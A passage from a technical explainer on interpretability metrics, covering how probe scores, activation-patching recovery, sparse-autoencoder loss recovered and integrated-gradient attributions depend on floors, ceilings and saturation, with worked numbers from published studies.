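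Headroom can vanish in two ways:

- **The target stops depending on the hidden variable.** If σ² is 0.1, raising τ² from 0 to 0.5 cuts a study's weight from 10 to 1.7. If σ² is 10, the same change only cuts the weight from 0.100 to 0.095. The sampling variances alone then predict T almost perfectly, and the floor rises towards the ceiling.
- **The evidence stops revealing the hidden variable.** When sampling noise is large, the scatter of the estimates says little about τ². The information that one study provides about τ² is proportional to 1/(σ² + τ²)², so doubling the total variance cuts it to a quarter. The ceiling then falls towards the floor.

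Garg proves an upper limit on the headroom for each case. The limit from the target's dependence on the hidden variable Z is E[L² Var(Z | O)] / Var(T), where L is the fastest rate at which the target T can change with Z for a given O. The limit from the evidence about Z is M² × MI / (2 Var(T)), where M is the most that Z can change T and MI is the information (in nats) that X provides about Z beyond O. If either limit is close to zero, a probe can show little, however good the model is.

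### The same representation on poorer data

When Garg changed the simulated data, sampling noise rose from 31% to 71% of a typical study's total variance. A larger σ² could have removed headroom in both ways at once. Garg wrote the simulation, so he could calculate the exact floor and ceiling. The table shows the conditional gain next to the scores mentioned earlier.

| | Original data | Changed data |
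|---|---|---|
| Probe R² | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Headroom | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| U | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Conditional gain (linear probes) | 0.58 | 0.31 |

The falling ceiling accounts for about four fifths of the lost headroom, so the main cause was that the estimates contained less information about τ². The rise in U is not meaningful, since the standard deviation of U between training runs was 0.06 to 0.08. Probes for τ² itself showed the same pattern, with R² falling from 0.64 to 0.34 while U went from 0.84 to 0.85.

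The representation would have seemed to become about half as informative under conditional probing alone, which accounts for the floor but not the ceiling. When Garg divided the conditional gain by the headroom, which he also estimated with linear methods here, he got 0.95 on both datasets.

The network's squared error rose from 1.03 times that of an ideal estimator on the original data to 2.08 times on the changed data, even though U did not change. Some of this increase was unavoidable because the ideal estimator knows τ², which was harder to infer from the changed data. Garg did not calculate the lowest error possible without knowing τ², so it is unclear how much of the gap came from the network making poor use of the information it still had.

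In real data, very different scores can correspond to similar shares of headroom. Garg also probed scGPT, a model trained on gene activity in single cells, for a quantity that partly depends on sequencing depth (how thoroughly the cells were sequenced). In one dataset, the probe's R² was 0.81 and sequencing depth alone gave a floor of 0.60, so the probe recovered 57% of the headroom. In another, the R² was 0.57 and the floor was 0.13, so the probe recovered 52%.

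### Four published claims

Garg then re-examined four well-known claims about language models. Here O is a crude description of the text, such as counts of the short letter sequences in a place name. In the strict mathematical sense, O leaves almost no headroom, because a place name's spelling contains nearly everything the model received. Garg's floor is instead an estimate of how well standard prediction methods can learn the target from such features, using only the probe's own training examples. The headroom above this floor is what the model can add through its knowledge or computation.

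The table uses R² for places and accuracy for everything else. Where it gives two values, they are for a smaller and a larger version of Llama-2, an open language model from Meta.

| Claim | Floor | Probe | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.70 / 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.63 / 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −0.17 / 0.04 |
| Othello, black or white, linear probe | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
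| Othello, black or white, nonlinear probe | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Othello, mine or theirs, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Truth, from number comparisons to translations | 0.49 | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.94 |
| User's age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.11 |

#### Places

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained linear probes to predict a place's coordinates from Llama-2's activations at the end of the place's name. Spelling explains much of the probes' scores, because names such as "Iowa's Dallas County" reveal the region. But for the world and the US, the probes accounted for 63% to 77% of what spelling left unexplained.

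The claim does not hold for New York City. The larger model's score lies within the floor's confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.37, and the smaller model's score lies below it. Many of the names contain boroughs or numbers, which the probes may have detected. Gurnee and Tegmark took the larger model's better score as a hint that large enough models could eventually form detailed maps of individual cities, but their own check was less encouraging. They left out one borough at a time when training the probe and measured the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to a place's true location than its own predicted location was. Random guessing gives an error of 0.5. For the larger model, the error rose from 0.26 to 0.43 when the borough was left out.

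Even the high U for world places could come from a model that has no map. Gurnee and Tegmark describe a model that encodes only which country each place is in. A probe could learn the countries' coordinates from its training labels and put every city at the centre of its country. Such a model would beat a floor based on spelling without representing space at all. Testing this explanation requires either a floor that includes the country or a test on countries left out of the probe's training data. In Gurnee and Tegmark's version of the second test, the larger model's error rose from 0.07 to 0.16, still far better than guessing. The probes placed the missing countries in roughly the right direction but not at the right coordinates, which Gurnee and Tegmark call weak evidence for a real spatial representation.

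#### The Othello board

In Othello, two players place discs on a board, and a move flips any opposing discs that it encloses. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on lists of moves and then probed it for the state of each square: black, white or empty. Garg's floor for this task is the accuracy from labelling each square by who placed its disc, ignoring all flips. This gets 80%, while always guessing "empty" gets 46%. His linear probe scored 74%, below that floor, so it gives no evidence that the model tracks flips.

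Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that labelling each disc as the current player's or the opponent's better describes what the model encodes. With these labels, linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy. In Garg's replication, a linear probe with the same labels recovered 92% of the headroom above the no-flips floor, which is strong evidence that the model computes the flips.

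The U of 0.45 for the nonlinear black-or-white probe is probably much too low. Garg trained that probe on only about 4,700 positions per square and got 89% accuracy, while Li and colleagues had reached 98.3%. Garg's formula gives a U of about 0.9 for their score, although the two test sets are not strictly comparable. Yuan and Søgaard (*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, 2025) later trained seven language models on the game and also concluded that the models learn the board, with accuracies of up to 99% in an unsupervised test.

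The conclusion in this case also depends on the type of floor. Li and colleagues used an untrained network as their baseline, and linear probes on it scored 71% to 73%. The 77% to 80% they measured for their main trained model is a small improvement over that baseline but no improvement over the no-flips floor. In Nanda and colleagues' study, a linear probe on an untrained network scored only 34% to 37%, less than always guessing "empty" would score, which suggests a problem with that baseline.

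#### Truth

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark argue that large language models represent the truth of a statement along a direction in their activations. Garg tried to predict truth from wording alone. Accuracy was close to chance (50%) on most of the datasets, but it reached 99% and 97% on two sets of number comparisons, because the wording of the numbers reveals the answer. A probe trained and tested on one of those two sets can therefore score at most three percentage points higher than a prediction from wording alone.

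Testing a probe on a dataset it wasn't trained on is more informative, because most wording cues do not carry over. When Garg trained his wording-based predictor on the number comparisons and tested it on Spanish–English translations, it scored 49%, compared with 97% for the published probes.

One transfer that failed was from "larger than" statements to "smaller than" statements. The wording-based predictor got 0% right because every cue had reversed its meaning. The probes got 7% in the smaller model and 55% in the larger one. One would expect a score like 7% from a probe that had learned which number is bigger rather than which statement is true. Garg does not calculate U when the floor is so far below chance, because a probe would then get credit just for failing less badly.

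#### User attributes

In 2024, Chen and colleagues trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat, with accuracies of 94% to 98%. Language models wrote the conversations, playing users with a given attribute. Garg's predictor reached 92% to 98% from the wording alone. If we take its accuracy on each attribute as the floor, every probe's accuracy lies within the floor's confidence interval.

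The floor is only 2 to 8 points below 100%, which leaves too little headroom to tell whether the model represents its user. It also means that small differences in accuracy produce large values of U. For a second set of probes, which Chen and colleagues used to steer the model, U ranged from −0.09 to −1.17, although their accuracies were at most 4 points below the floor. Garg compares the raw scores instead. Part of the floor came from the style of the model that wrote the conversations. When Garg trained his predictor on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%. Testing whether the model represents its user would require conversations in which the wording does not reveal the attribute.

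### How much U depends on the choices behind it

The choice of O can decide the answer. For the black-or-white Othello board, Garg tried three versions, each containing the one before:

| What the floor knows | Floor | U, nonlinear probe | U, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and position of the square | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Also the last four moves | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| Also who placed each disc, and when | 0.80 | 0.45 | −0.30 |

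Depending on the version of O, the same linear probe recovers a third of the headroom or none of it. But with the mine-or-theirs labels, U stays between 0.92 and 0.96 for all three versions. U was also stable in a chemistry experiment, where Garg probed a model for one of a molecule's energy levels. It fell only from 0.71 to 0.69 as he expanded O from the molecule's composition to a detailed physical description. He recommends declaring O before looking at the probe scores and, if there is no obvious choice, reporting U for a series of versions like this one. Using a different O addresses a different question, so a paper that reports only one value of U should explain why its question matters.

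The ceiling is less well founded for language models. Nobody knows how well an ideal reader could date a news headline from its text, so Garg sets the ceiling to 1 for everything except Othello, where the moves determine the board exactly. If the true ceiling is below 1, a positive U is too small. For headlines, the larger Llama-2 model had a U of 0.54, which would be about 0.66 with a ceiling of 0.9.

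Estimating the ceiling from data can produce the opposite error, because a method that is too weak makes the ceiling too low and U too high. In the experiment with simulated studies, linear methods put the ceiling at 0.63, although the exact value was 0.82. A linear probe with an R² of 0.60 then appeared to recover 95% of the headroom, while the exact floor and ceiling give about 73%. An underestimated floor also inflates U, and a better predictor could raise the estimated floors for all four published claims. Garg treats the U values for these claims as approximate because his choice of ceiling lowers them and an underestimated floor raises them.

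### Information that the model does not use

Even a U of 1 would show only that the information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) compared Othello models with one, four and eight layers. After the first layer, probes read the board about equally well from all of them. But changing the board representation inside the one-layer model did not affect its choice of next move as it should have if the model were using the board. The four-layer model did respond, much like the eight-layer one. Nanda and colleagues intervened in a similar way on the original eight-layer model, shifting its activations along the directions their probes had found. Its predicted moves then had an average of 0.10 errors relative to the altered board, compared with 2.72 without the shift.

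## Activation patching: output scores and reference runs

Activation patching tests whether a model uses a piece of information, which a probe cannot show. It takes three runs of the model, which Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate with landmarks. In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the researchers save its activations. In the corrupted run, it reads "The Colosseum is in". In the patched run, it reads the corrupted prompt again, but the researchers replace the activation of one component with the saved one. They measure the same score in all three runs, such as the probability of "Paris", and calculate the normalised recovery:

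recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean score. The formula has the same form as Garg's U, with the corrupted run's score as the floor and the clean run's score as the ceiling. But neither score is a true limit, because a patch can push the score below the floor if the component is harmful, and sometimes above the ceiling. The same formula applies when researchers patch many components at once, or swap written reasoning steps instead of activations.

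### How a low probability hides harmful components

Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.02 in the corrupted run. A patch that raises its logit by 2, leaving the other tokens' logits unchanged, increases the probability to 0.13, a gain of 11 points. A patch that lowers its logit by 2 reduces the probability to 0.003, a loss of less than 2 points. The two patched components have equally strong effects on the logit, but the second looks almost inert on a chart of probabilities.

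Zhang and Nanda found this problem in the name task, where GPT-2 small has to continue a sentence about Mary and John with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had identified two "negative name mover" heads that work against the right name. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the sentences by changing the second "John" to "Mary" and patched each of the 144 heads in turn. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. Logit difference detected both negative heads, but probability detected only one.

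The original answer had an average probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no head could have an effect below −0.03, and detection required about −0.027. The missed head had an effect of −0.022, which did not count as detected even though it removed almost three quarters of the original answer's probability. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, that probability fell to 0.0005. They then detected neither harmful head using probability, but still detected both using logit difference.

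A milder corruption leaves more room for the score to fall but can cause other problems. Adding random noise to the model's representation of the second "John" left the right answer with a probability of 0.13, and both harmful heads could then be detected using probability as the score. However, the noise also put the model into states that never occurred in training. The name mover heads normally give 58% of their attention to the right name, but under noise they gave 26% to the right name and 21% to the wrong one. Scoring by probability also misidentified another head as harmful, although Wang and colleagues found that it helps with the task. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swapping words instead of adding noise, and they advise against using probability as the score.

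The choice of score can also change where in the text a model seems to process a fact. Zhang and Nanda patched activations in a larger version of GPT-2 at different tokens of a subject such as "The Eiffel Tower", using noise as the corruption. The last token had 1.74 times the total effect of the middle ones when measured by probability, but only 0.77 times their effect when measured by logit difference.

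Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend calculating several scores and trusting logit difference most when they disagree. They prefer it mainly because it is a mostly linear function of the residual stream, the running total to which a transformer's components add their outputs. A component's contribution to the logit difference is therefore about the same whatever the other components have added. By contrast, adding 2 logits to an answer can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. The logarithm of the probability avoids the floor, but it flattens out near the ceiling, because it can hardly rise once the right answer's probability is close to 1.

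### What logit difference misses

A patch can improve the logit difference by damaging the model. In the name task, the corrupted prompt makes the other name correct, so the logit difference might be +3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run. A patch that damaged the model so badly that it gave both names equal logits would produce a logit difference of 0, and so a recovery of 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about such false positives and advise checking the scores of the two answers separately. Restoring real information should make the right name more probable, so if the gain comes only from a less probable wrong name, damage is a plausible explanation.

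Logit difference also compares only the two tokens the researchers chose. This helps exclude components that make all names more likely, but it can make the model look more competent than it is, as with GPT-2 small's 99.3% score on the name task.

A change in logit difference may also occur without a corresponding change in the model's answers. In *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026) altered individual columns of weights in medical language models and measured the margin, which is the raw score of the right option minus that of the highest-scoring wrong one. In two of the models, altering a selected set of columns one at a time raised the average margin on the PubMedQA benchmark. Yet when the researchers replaced the activations of the whole set with average values, accuracy fell by 0.4 points in one model and 3.3 points in the other. The difference between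 the two interventions may explain part of the discrepancy. The researchers had also measured margins only on questions that the models already answered correctly, where a larger margin cannot produce more right answers.

Another option is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for all tokens are from those in the clean run. It detected both harmful heads in Zhang and Nanda's experiment, and it increases with deviations in either direction. But it also picks up changes unrelated to the task. Since each score fails in a different way, a result is more convincing if logit difference, the separate probabilities of the two answers and accuracy all support it.

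### Small gaps in weak models

Normalised recovery becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted scores are close together, as they often are in weak models. Suppose a weak model has an average logit difference of 0.3 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.4 in the patched run. The recovery is (0.4 − 0.1)/(0.3 − 0.1), or 1.5. Because these averages come from a limited sample of prompts, the patched average might be off by 0.2 in either direction, which would put the recovery anywhere from 0.5 to 2.5. In a strong model with a gap of 3 between the clean and corrupted runs, the same error would change the recovery by only 0.07.

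Errors in the reference runs also affect the recovery. If the weak model's true clean score were 0.1 instead of 0.3, the denominator would be zero. If it were lower still, the recovery would change sign.

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, a study of how language models count the letters in a word. The right answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and many of the models scored close to the chance level of 33%. The researchers kept only prompt pairs whose clean logit difference was positive and exceeded the corrupted one by more than 0.5. With a gap that large, an error of 0.2 in the patched score changes the recovery by at most 0.4.

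This rule also removes some misleading successes. Several of the models answered "1" to almost everything. If such a model favours "1" equally in both runs, there is no gap, so the pair is excluded even when "1" is correct. However, in the remaining pairs, the model already leaned towards the right answer and responded to the change in the prompt, so these pairs may not represent the failures the study set out to explain.

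Researchers also have to decide how to combine prompts. They can calculate a recovery for each prompt and average the results, or they can average the scores first and calculate one recovery. The two methods can give very different answers:

| | Corrupted | Patched | Clean | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with a large gap | 0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.25 |
| Prompt with a small gap | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.50 |
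| Average of the two recoveries | | | | 0.88 |
| Recovery from the average scores | 0.05 | 0.70 | 2.15 | 0.31 |

As with normalised gain, averaging the scores before normalising is usually safer, but the result mostly reflects the prompts with large gaps, and gaps with opposite signs cancel out. Publishing the unnormalised changes alongside either figure lets readers see whether a high recovery comes from a large effect or a small denominator.

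Datta and colleagues used a third method, weighting each recovery by its absolute value so that many near-zero effects would not dilute a few strong ones. This also gives outliers more influence, so the method is risky without a minimum gap like the one they imposed. For recoveries of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.5, the ordinary average is 0.45 and the weighted average is 1.27.

Some analyses clip recoveries to the range from 0 to 1, which makes harmful components look inert and can turn noise into an apparent effect. Suppose a component has no effect in either a weak model or a strong one. In the weak model, noise makes its measured recovery −0.5 on half of the prompts and 0.5 on the other half, so the average is 0 before clipping and 0.25 after. In the strong model, the noise is only 0.05 in each direction, so the clipped average is 0.025. After clipping, the component looks ten times as important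 in the weak model as in the strong one.

Clipping also hides recoveries above 1, which can be a sign that an explanation is incomplete. Suppose a model's helpful components add 6 to the logit difference and its harmful ones subtract 2, for a total of 4. A proposed circuit with helpful components that add 4 and no harmful ones would have a recovery of 1, even though it leaves out a third of the helpful contribution and all of the harmful one. If its helpful components added 5, the recovery would be 1.25, which at least shows that something is missing. Heimersheim and Nanda describe judging circuits in models with harmful components as an unsolved problem.

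### Loss recovered

A denominator can also be too large. Sparse autoencoders are networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that people can interpret the individual features. To check how much the rewriting loses, researchers put the reconstructed activations back into the language model and measure its loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next token. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a common way of normalising the result:

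loss recovered = (zero-ablation loss − reconstruction loss) / (zero-ablation loss − clean loss).

The zero-ablation loss is the model's loss when the researchers set the layer's activations to zero. The score is normalised recovery with this zeroed run in place of the corrupted one.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) criticises this reference point because setting the whole residual stream to zero removes everything the model has computed so far. The loss becomes so high that even a poor reconstruction is much better than the reference. When the researchers inserted the paper's 16-million-feature autoencoder into GPT-4, it recovered 98.2% of the loss, but the resulting loss was what they would expect from a language model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

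Both can be true, as an invented example shows. If the clean loss is 2.0 and the zero-ablation loss is 12.0, a reconstruction with a loss of 2.18 recovers 98.2% of the difference. Even a loss of 3.0, which would be a very serious deterioration in a modern language model, recovers 90%. If the reference loss were 3.0, the first reconstruction would recover 82% and the second would recover nothing.

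*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* prefers the comparison with training compute, which spreads out the differences near the top of the scale. This comparison requires knowing how the model's loss falls with compute, and many outside researchers lack that information. Like any measure based on loss, it also can't establish that the features are interpretable, since a reconstruction can preserve the model's predictions without having interpretable features.

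*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows how scores are compressed near the ceiling. In one comparison, loss recovered was 0.995 for an autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens and 0.997 for one trained on 500 million. The gain is only 0.002, but the shortfall from a perfect score fell by roughly 40%, from 0.005 to 0.003 (rounding makes this percentage imprecise). An automated score for the features' interpretability rose from 0.65 to 0.69.

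### Perfect scores on untrained models

In the most ambitious use of patching, researchers try to show that a network implements a particular algorithm. One simple algorithm for the name task first determines whether the order of names is ABAB ("A and B … A gave to B") or ABBA, then picks the name accordingly. If a network works this way, some part of its activations should encode the order. Copying that part from a run on an ABBA sentence into a run on an ABAB sentence should change the network's answer exactly as changing the order would change the algorithm's. Interchange intervention accuracy, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines formally, is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

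The order may not have its own neurons, so researchers look for it with an alignment map, an invertible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates between runs and convert the result back into activations. They train the map to make the network's answers match the algorithm's.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, showed that interchange interventions can succeed on untrained networks. They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With flexible non-linear maps, interchange accuracy reached 100% on randomly initialized models of every size. The largest model only began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but the most flexible map gave almost perfect accuracy at every stage of training. Linear maps did so only once the model was fully trained.

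Sutter and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm for a task that the network solves. Two of the assumptions explain why. Each layer must keep different inputs distinguishable, and for every possible output there must be some activations that produce it. A sufficiently complex map can then identify the inputs from the activations, work out what the algorithm would answer, and supply activations that lead to that answer. The map does the work that the researchers attribute to the network. (The experiments go further than the theorem, since the untrained models could not solve the task.)

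The proof does not guarantee that researchers can find such a map from limited data, or that the map will work on new inputs. One algorithm for a different task stayed at about 50% with every type of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the maps still being too small. But the perfect scores on untrained language models came from test data not used to train the maps.

The floor is the score of an untrained copy of the network, as it is for probes that can learn a task by themselves. If the untrained copy scores 100%, the same score from the trained network is no evidence that it uses the algorithm. Restricting the maps to linear functions lowers the floor but assumes that the network stores its variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map should be.

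### Random perturbations of the same size

Changing an activation can harm a model simply because the change is large or in a sensitive place. To control for this, Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, compared two interventions on MambaVision, a family of image classifiers. In the first, they replaced the output of one block at a time with its average value. In the second, the null control, they calculated the change this replacement makes to each activation, shuffled it across the entries of the activation vector, and added the shuffled version instead. The shuffled change has the same size and enters at the same point, but no longer corresponds to what the block computed.

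In the smallest MambaVision model, the real and shuffled ablations did almost the same damage. Averaged over all blocks, the 90% interval for the difference in accuracy was −0.04 to +0.02 percentage points, well within the 0.10 margin that Kousar and Zia had set for treating the two as equivalent. As positive controls, they ran the test on two other image classifiers, DeiT-Small and Swin-T. For some blocks, the real ablation did more damage than the shuffled one, by up to 4.2 points in DeiT-Small and 1.0 in Swin-T, so the test can detect the loss of content.

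But the MambaVision result is partly a floor effect. Removing a block lowered this model's accuracy by only 0.34 points on average, compared with 1.7 and 2.1 points in the other two classifiers, which left little room for a difference between real and shuffled damage. When Kousar and Zia divided the differences by the damage, MambaVision's result for accuracy was similar to Swin-T's, though still far below DeiT-Small's. Removing all blocks of the same type at once did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects, far more than shuffled changes to the same blocks. The blocks evidently contribute content, but when one is removed, the others largely make up for it.

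A control of this kind would also help identify false positives from logit difference. Researchers could shuffle the difference between a component's clean and corrupted activations, add the result to the corrupted run, and calculate the recovery. If the shuffled version recovers as much as the real patch, the gain probably comes from general damage. But shuffling can be unusually harmful when it moves large values into entries that are normally small, so Kousar and Zia also tested a version that only flipped the signs of some entries. Matching the number of components is a weaker control. Shreyas and colleagues compared their selected columns with random ones, but did not match them for layer or weight size.

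### Effects that depend on other components

The three runs at the start of this section are an example of denoising, which restores one component in a corrupted run. The reverse, noising, inserts one corrupted activation into a clean run. Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with two simple circuits. If the output needs both A and B, restoring A alone does not recover it, but corrupting A alone breaks it. If either A or B is enough, restoring A recovers the output, but corrupting A has no effect because B is still intact.

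Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measure this discrepancy with four runs:

interaction = (clean − noised) − (denoised − corrupted).

The first bracket is the effect of corrupting the component while the rest of the model is clean, and the second is the effect of restoring it while the rest is corrupted. If the component contributed the same amount in both settings, the interaction would be zero. For one of the name mover heads in GPT-2 small, denoising raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than for any other head. Noising lowered it by only 0.294, which ranked the head twelfth, so the interaction was −2.281. Heads that detect repeated names showed the opposite pattern. Noising them clearly affected the score, but denoising them had almost no effect because the heads that use their information were still corrupted.

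How much the two effects disagree depends on the prompts and the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all heads by each effect and correlated the rankings. On the name task in GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.92 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names and 0.51 when it used unrelated names. With unrelated names in GPT-2 medium, it was 0.15. They prove that the interaction cannot exceed the product of three quantities: how far the corruption moves the component, how far it moves the signals that bypass the component, and how strongly the score curves between the runs. The interaction is therefore small when the prompts are similar and zero when the score responds linearly.

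The curvature can come from the score alone. Suppose that two components each independently add 2 logits to the right answer, and that the answer's probability is 0.02 when both are corrupted. Restoring one of them raises the probability by 11 points, to 0.13. In the clean run the probability is 0.53, so corrupting one lowers it by 40 points. The 29-point difference between these effects is an interaction in probability, even though the components do not interact in logits.

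Some interactions remain even on a better scale. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small with those from a corrupted prompt, which lowered the logit difference by 3.68. Replacing only the 26 heads of the published circuit for the name task lowered it by 4.75, or 129% of the supposed maximum. The other heads support the right name when the circuit is intact but push towards the wrong one when it is corrupted. The value above 100% therefore reflects a real property of the model, which clipping would hide. Corrupting every head may not produce the largest possible effect.

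Some effects carry over from one setting to another. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, point out that patching one head at a time cannot test this. When researchers patch an earlier head, later heads recompute their outputs, and when they patch a later head, the earlier one keeps its clean output. Neither run isolates the later head's effect while the earlier head is changed. Kadu and colleagues added the two missing runs for a connection in the name circuit. They changed an earlier head that influences the name movers, then measured the score once with the name mover's output replaced and once with it held at its clean value. Replacing the output had nearly the same effect whether or not the earlier head was changed, with a median difference of 2.62% of the effect's typical size.

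This result is compatible with the large interaction of the name mover head above. That interaction compares a clean model with one in which everything else is corrupted, whereas Kadu and colleagues changed a single earlier head and controlled the name mover's output directly. They call their finding exploratory because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive, although a replication on 24 new prompts, with criteria fixed in advance, gave similarly small changes.

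## Gradient attribution: contributions hidden by saturation

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for each component tested. Gradients take much less computation, because a single backward pass (a calculation that works back from the output towards the input) gives them for every input and component at once. But a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes around the current input. If the output has already levelled off, which is known as saturation, the gradient can be zero even for the inputs that caused it to reach that level.

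### Two functions with a flat top

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network that computes f(x) = min(1, x). At x = 2 the gradient is 0, because a slightly larger or smaller x gives the same output. The gradient therefore misses x's contribution, which is the whole output. Deleting x (setting it to 0) reveals this contribution, because the output falls from 1 to 0.

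With two inputs, deletion can fail as well. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a network equivalent to f = min(1, x₁ + x₂). At (1, 1), both gradients are 0. Setting either input to 0 leaves the output at min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, so both inputs look irrelevant until they are deleted together. The name mover heads and their backups in GPT-2 small cause a similar problem for ablation.

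Saturation depends on the function and the point where one evaluates it, so a network can be just as saturated when its answer is wrong as when it is right.

### Confident answers

Converting raw scores into probabilities adds another source of saturation. If the other tokens' raw scores stay fixed, the slope of a token's probability p with respect to its own raw score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% but only about 0.01 when p is 99% or 1%. So if a component adds the same amount to the right answer's raw score in two models, its gradient will be about 25 times smaller in a model that gives that answer a probability of 99% than in one that gives it 50%.

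Suppose a component adds 5 to the right answer's raw score, and the answer has a probability of 99%. Judging by the gradient, removing the component would lower that probability by 5 × 0.0099, or about 5 percentage points. The actual drop would be 59 points, to 40%, because the probability curve gets much steeper as the score falls.

Taking the gradient of the raw score or the logit difference avoids this problem, but not saturation inside the network. Attention heads, for example, use the same conversion to weight the earlier tokens. When a head gives nearly all its weight to one token, the gradients for the signals that set those weights are close to zero. *AtP* (2024) therefore recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses gradients only for the rest of the computation.

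### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed averaging the gradient over a path instead of taking it at one point. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, to the actual input x. The attribution for input i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where F is the model's output and α is the position along the path, from 0 to 1.

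For f(x) = min(1, x) with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1. For min(1, x₁ + x₂), if both inputs rise together from 0 to 1, the output levels off when each reaches 0.5, so each input gets an attribution of 0.5.

In both examples the attributions add up to the change in output between the baseline and the input. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness and prove that it holds in general. In practice, they approximate the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

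Completeness also means that a weak model's attributions have a small sum. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 26% with the question and 25% with a blank baseline, the attributions must sum to one percentage point. Individual attributions can still be large if they have opposite signs, but expressing them as shares of the total would mean dividing by a number close to zero.

The choice of path is partly a convention. For min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients assigns the whole output to x₁. Another method, which switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over all orders, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective. They argued that integrated gradients was the only path method to treat interchangeable inputs equally. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of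 the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that others have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and proves uniqueness under several other sets of assumptions.

### Noise from the flat part of the path

Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, found that in three image classifiers the flat part of the path, where the output hardly changes, determined the result more than the steep part. They split each path at the point where the raw score of the correct class had completed 90% of its rise and calculated separate attributions for the two parts. The table shows averages over 2,500 images.

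| | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the split along the path | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Size of flat-part attributions relative to steep-part attributions | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Similarity of the full result to the steep part | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Similarity of the full result to the flat part | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

Completeness does not prevent the flat part of the path from dominating the attribution map. It requires that part's attributions to sum to 10% of the total change in output, but attributions of +3 and −3 on two pixels cancel in the sum and still dominate the map. Gradients with respect to individual pixels can be far from zero even where the output is flat along the path.

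The flat part's attributions also seem less accurate. Miglani and colleagues deleted the highest-ranked pixels in one test and the lowest-ranked in another, then measured the area between the two output curves. A larger area means the ranking better predicts which pixels matter. For Inception-v3, the area was 0.28 for the steep part alone, 0.25 for the full path and 0.16 for the flat part. The order was the same for the other two classifiers.

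Using the probability instead of the raw score can reduce this noise, because the factor p(1 − p), which hides contributions at the end of the path, also shrinks the gradients wherever the model is already confident. Miglani and colleagues caution that this works only if the probability gets close to 1. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) instead concentrates the calculation where the output changes, and *IG2* (2024) replaces the straight line with a path that leaves the flat region quickly.

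### Attribution patching

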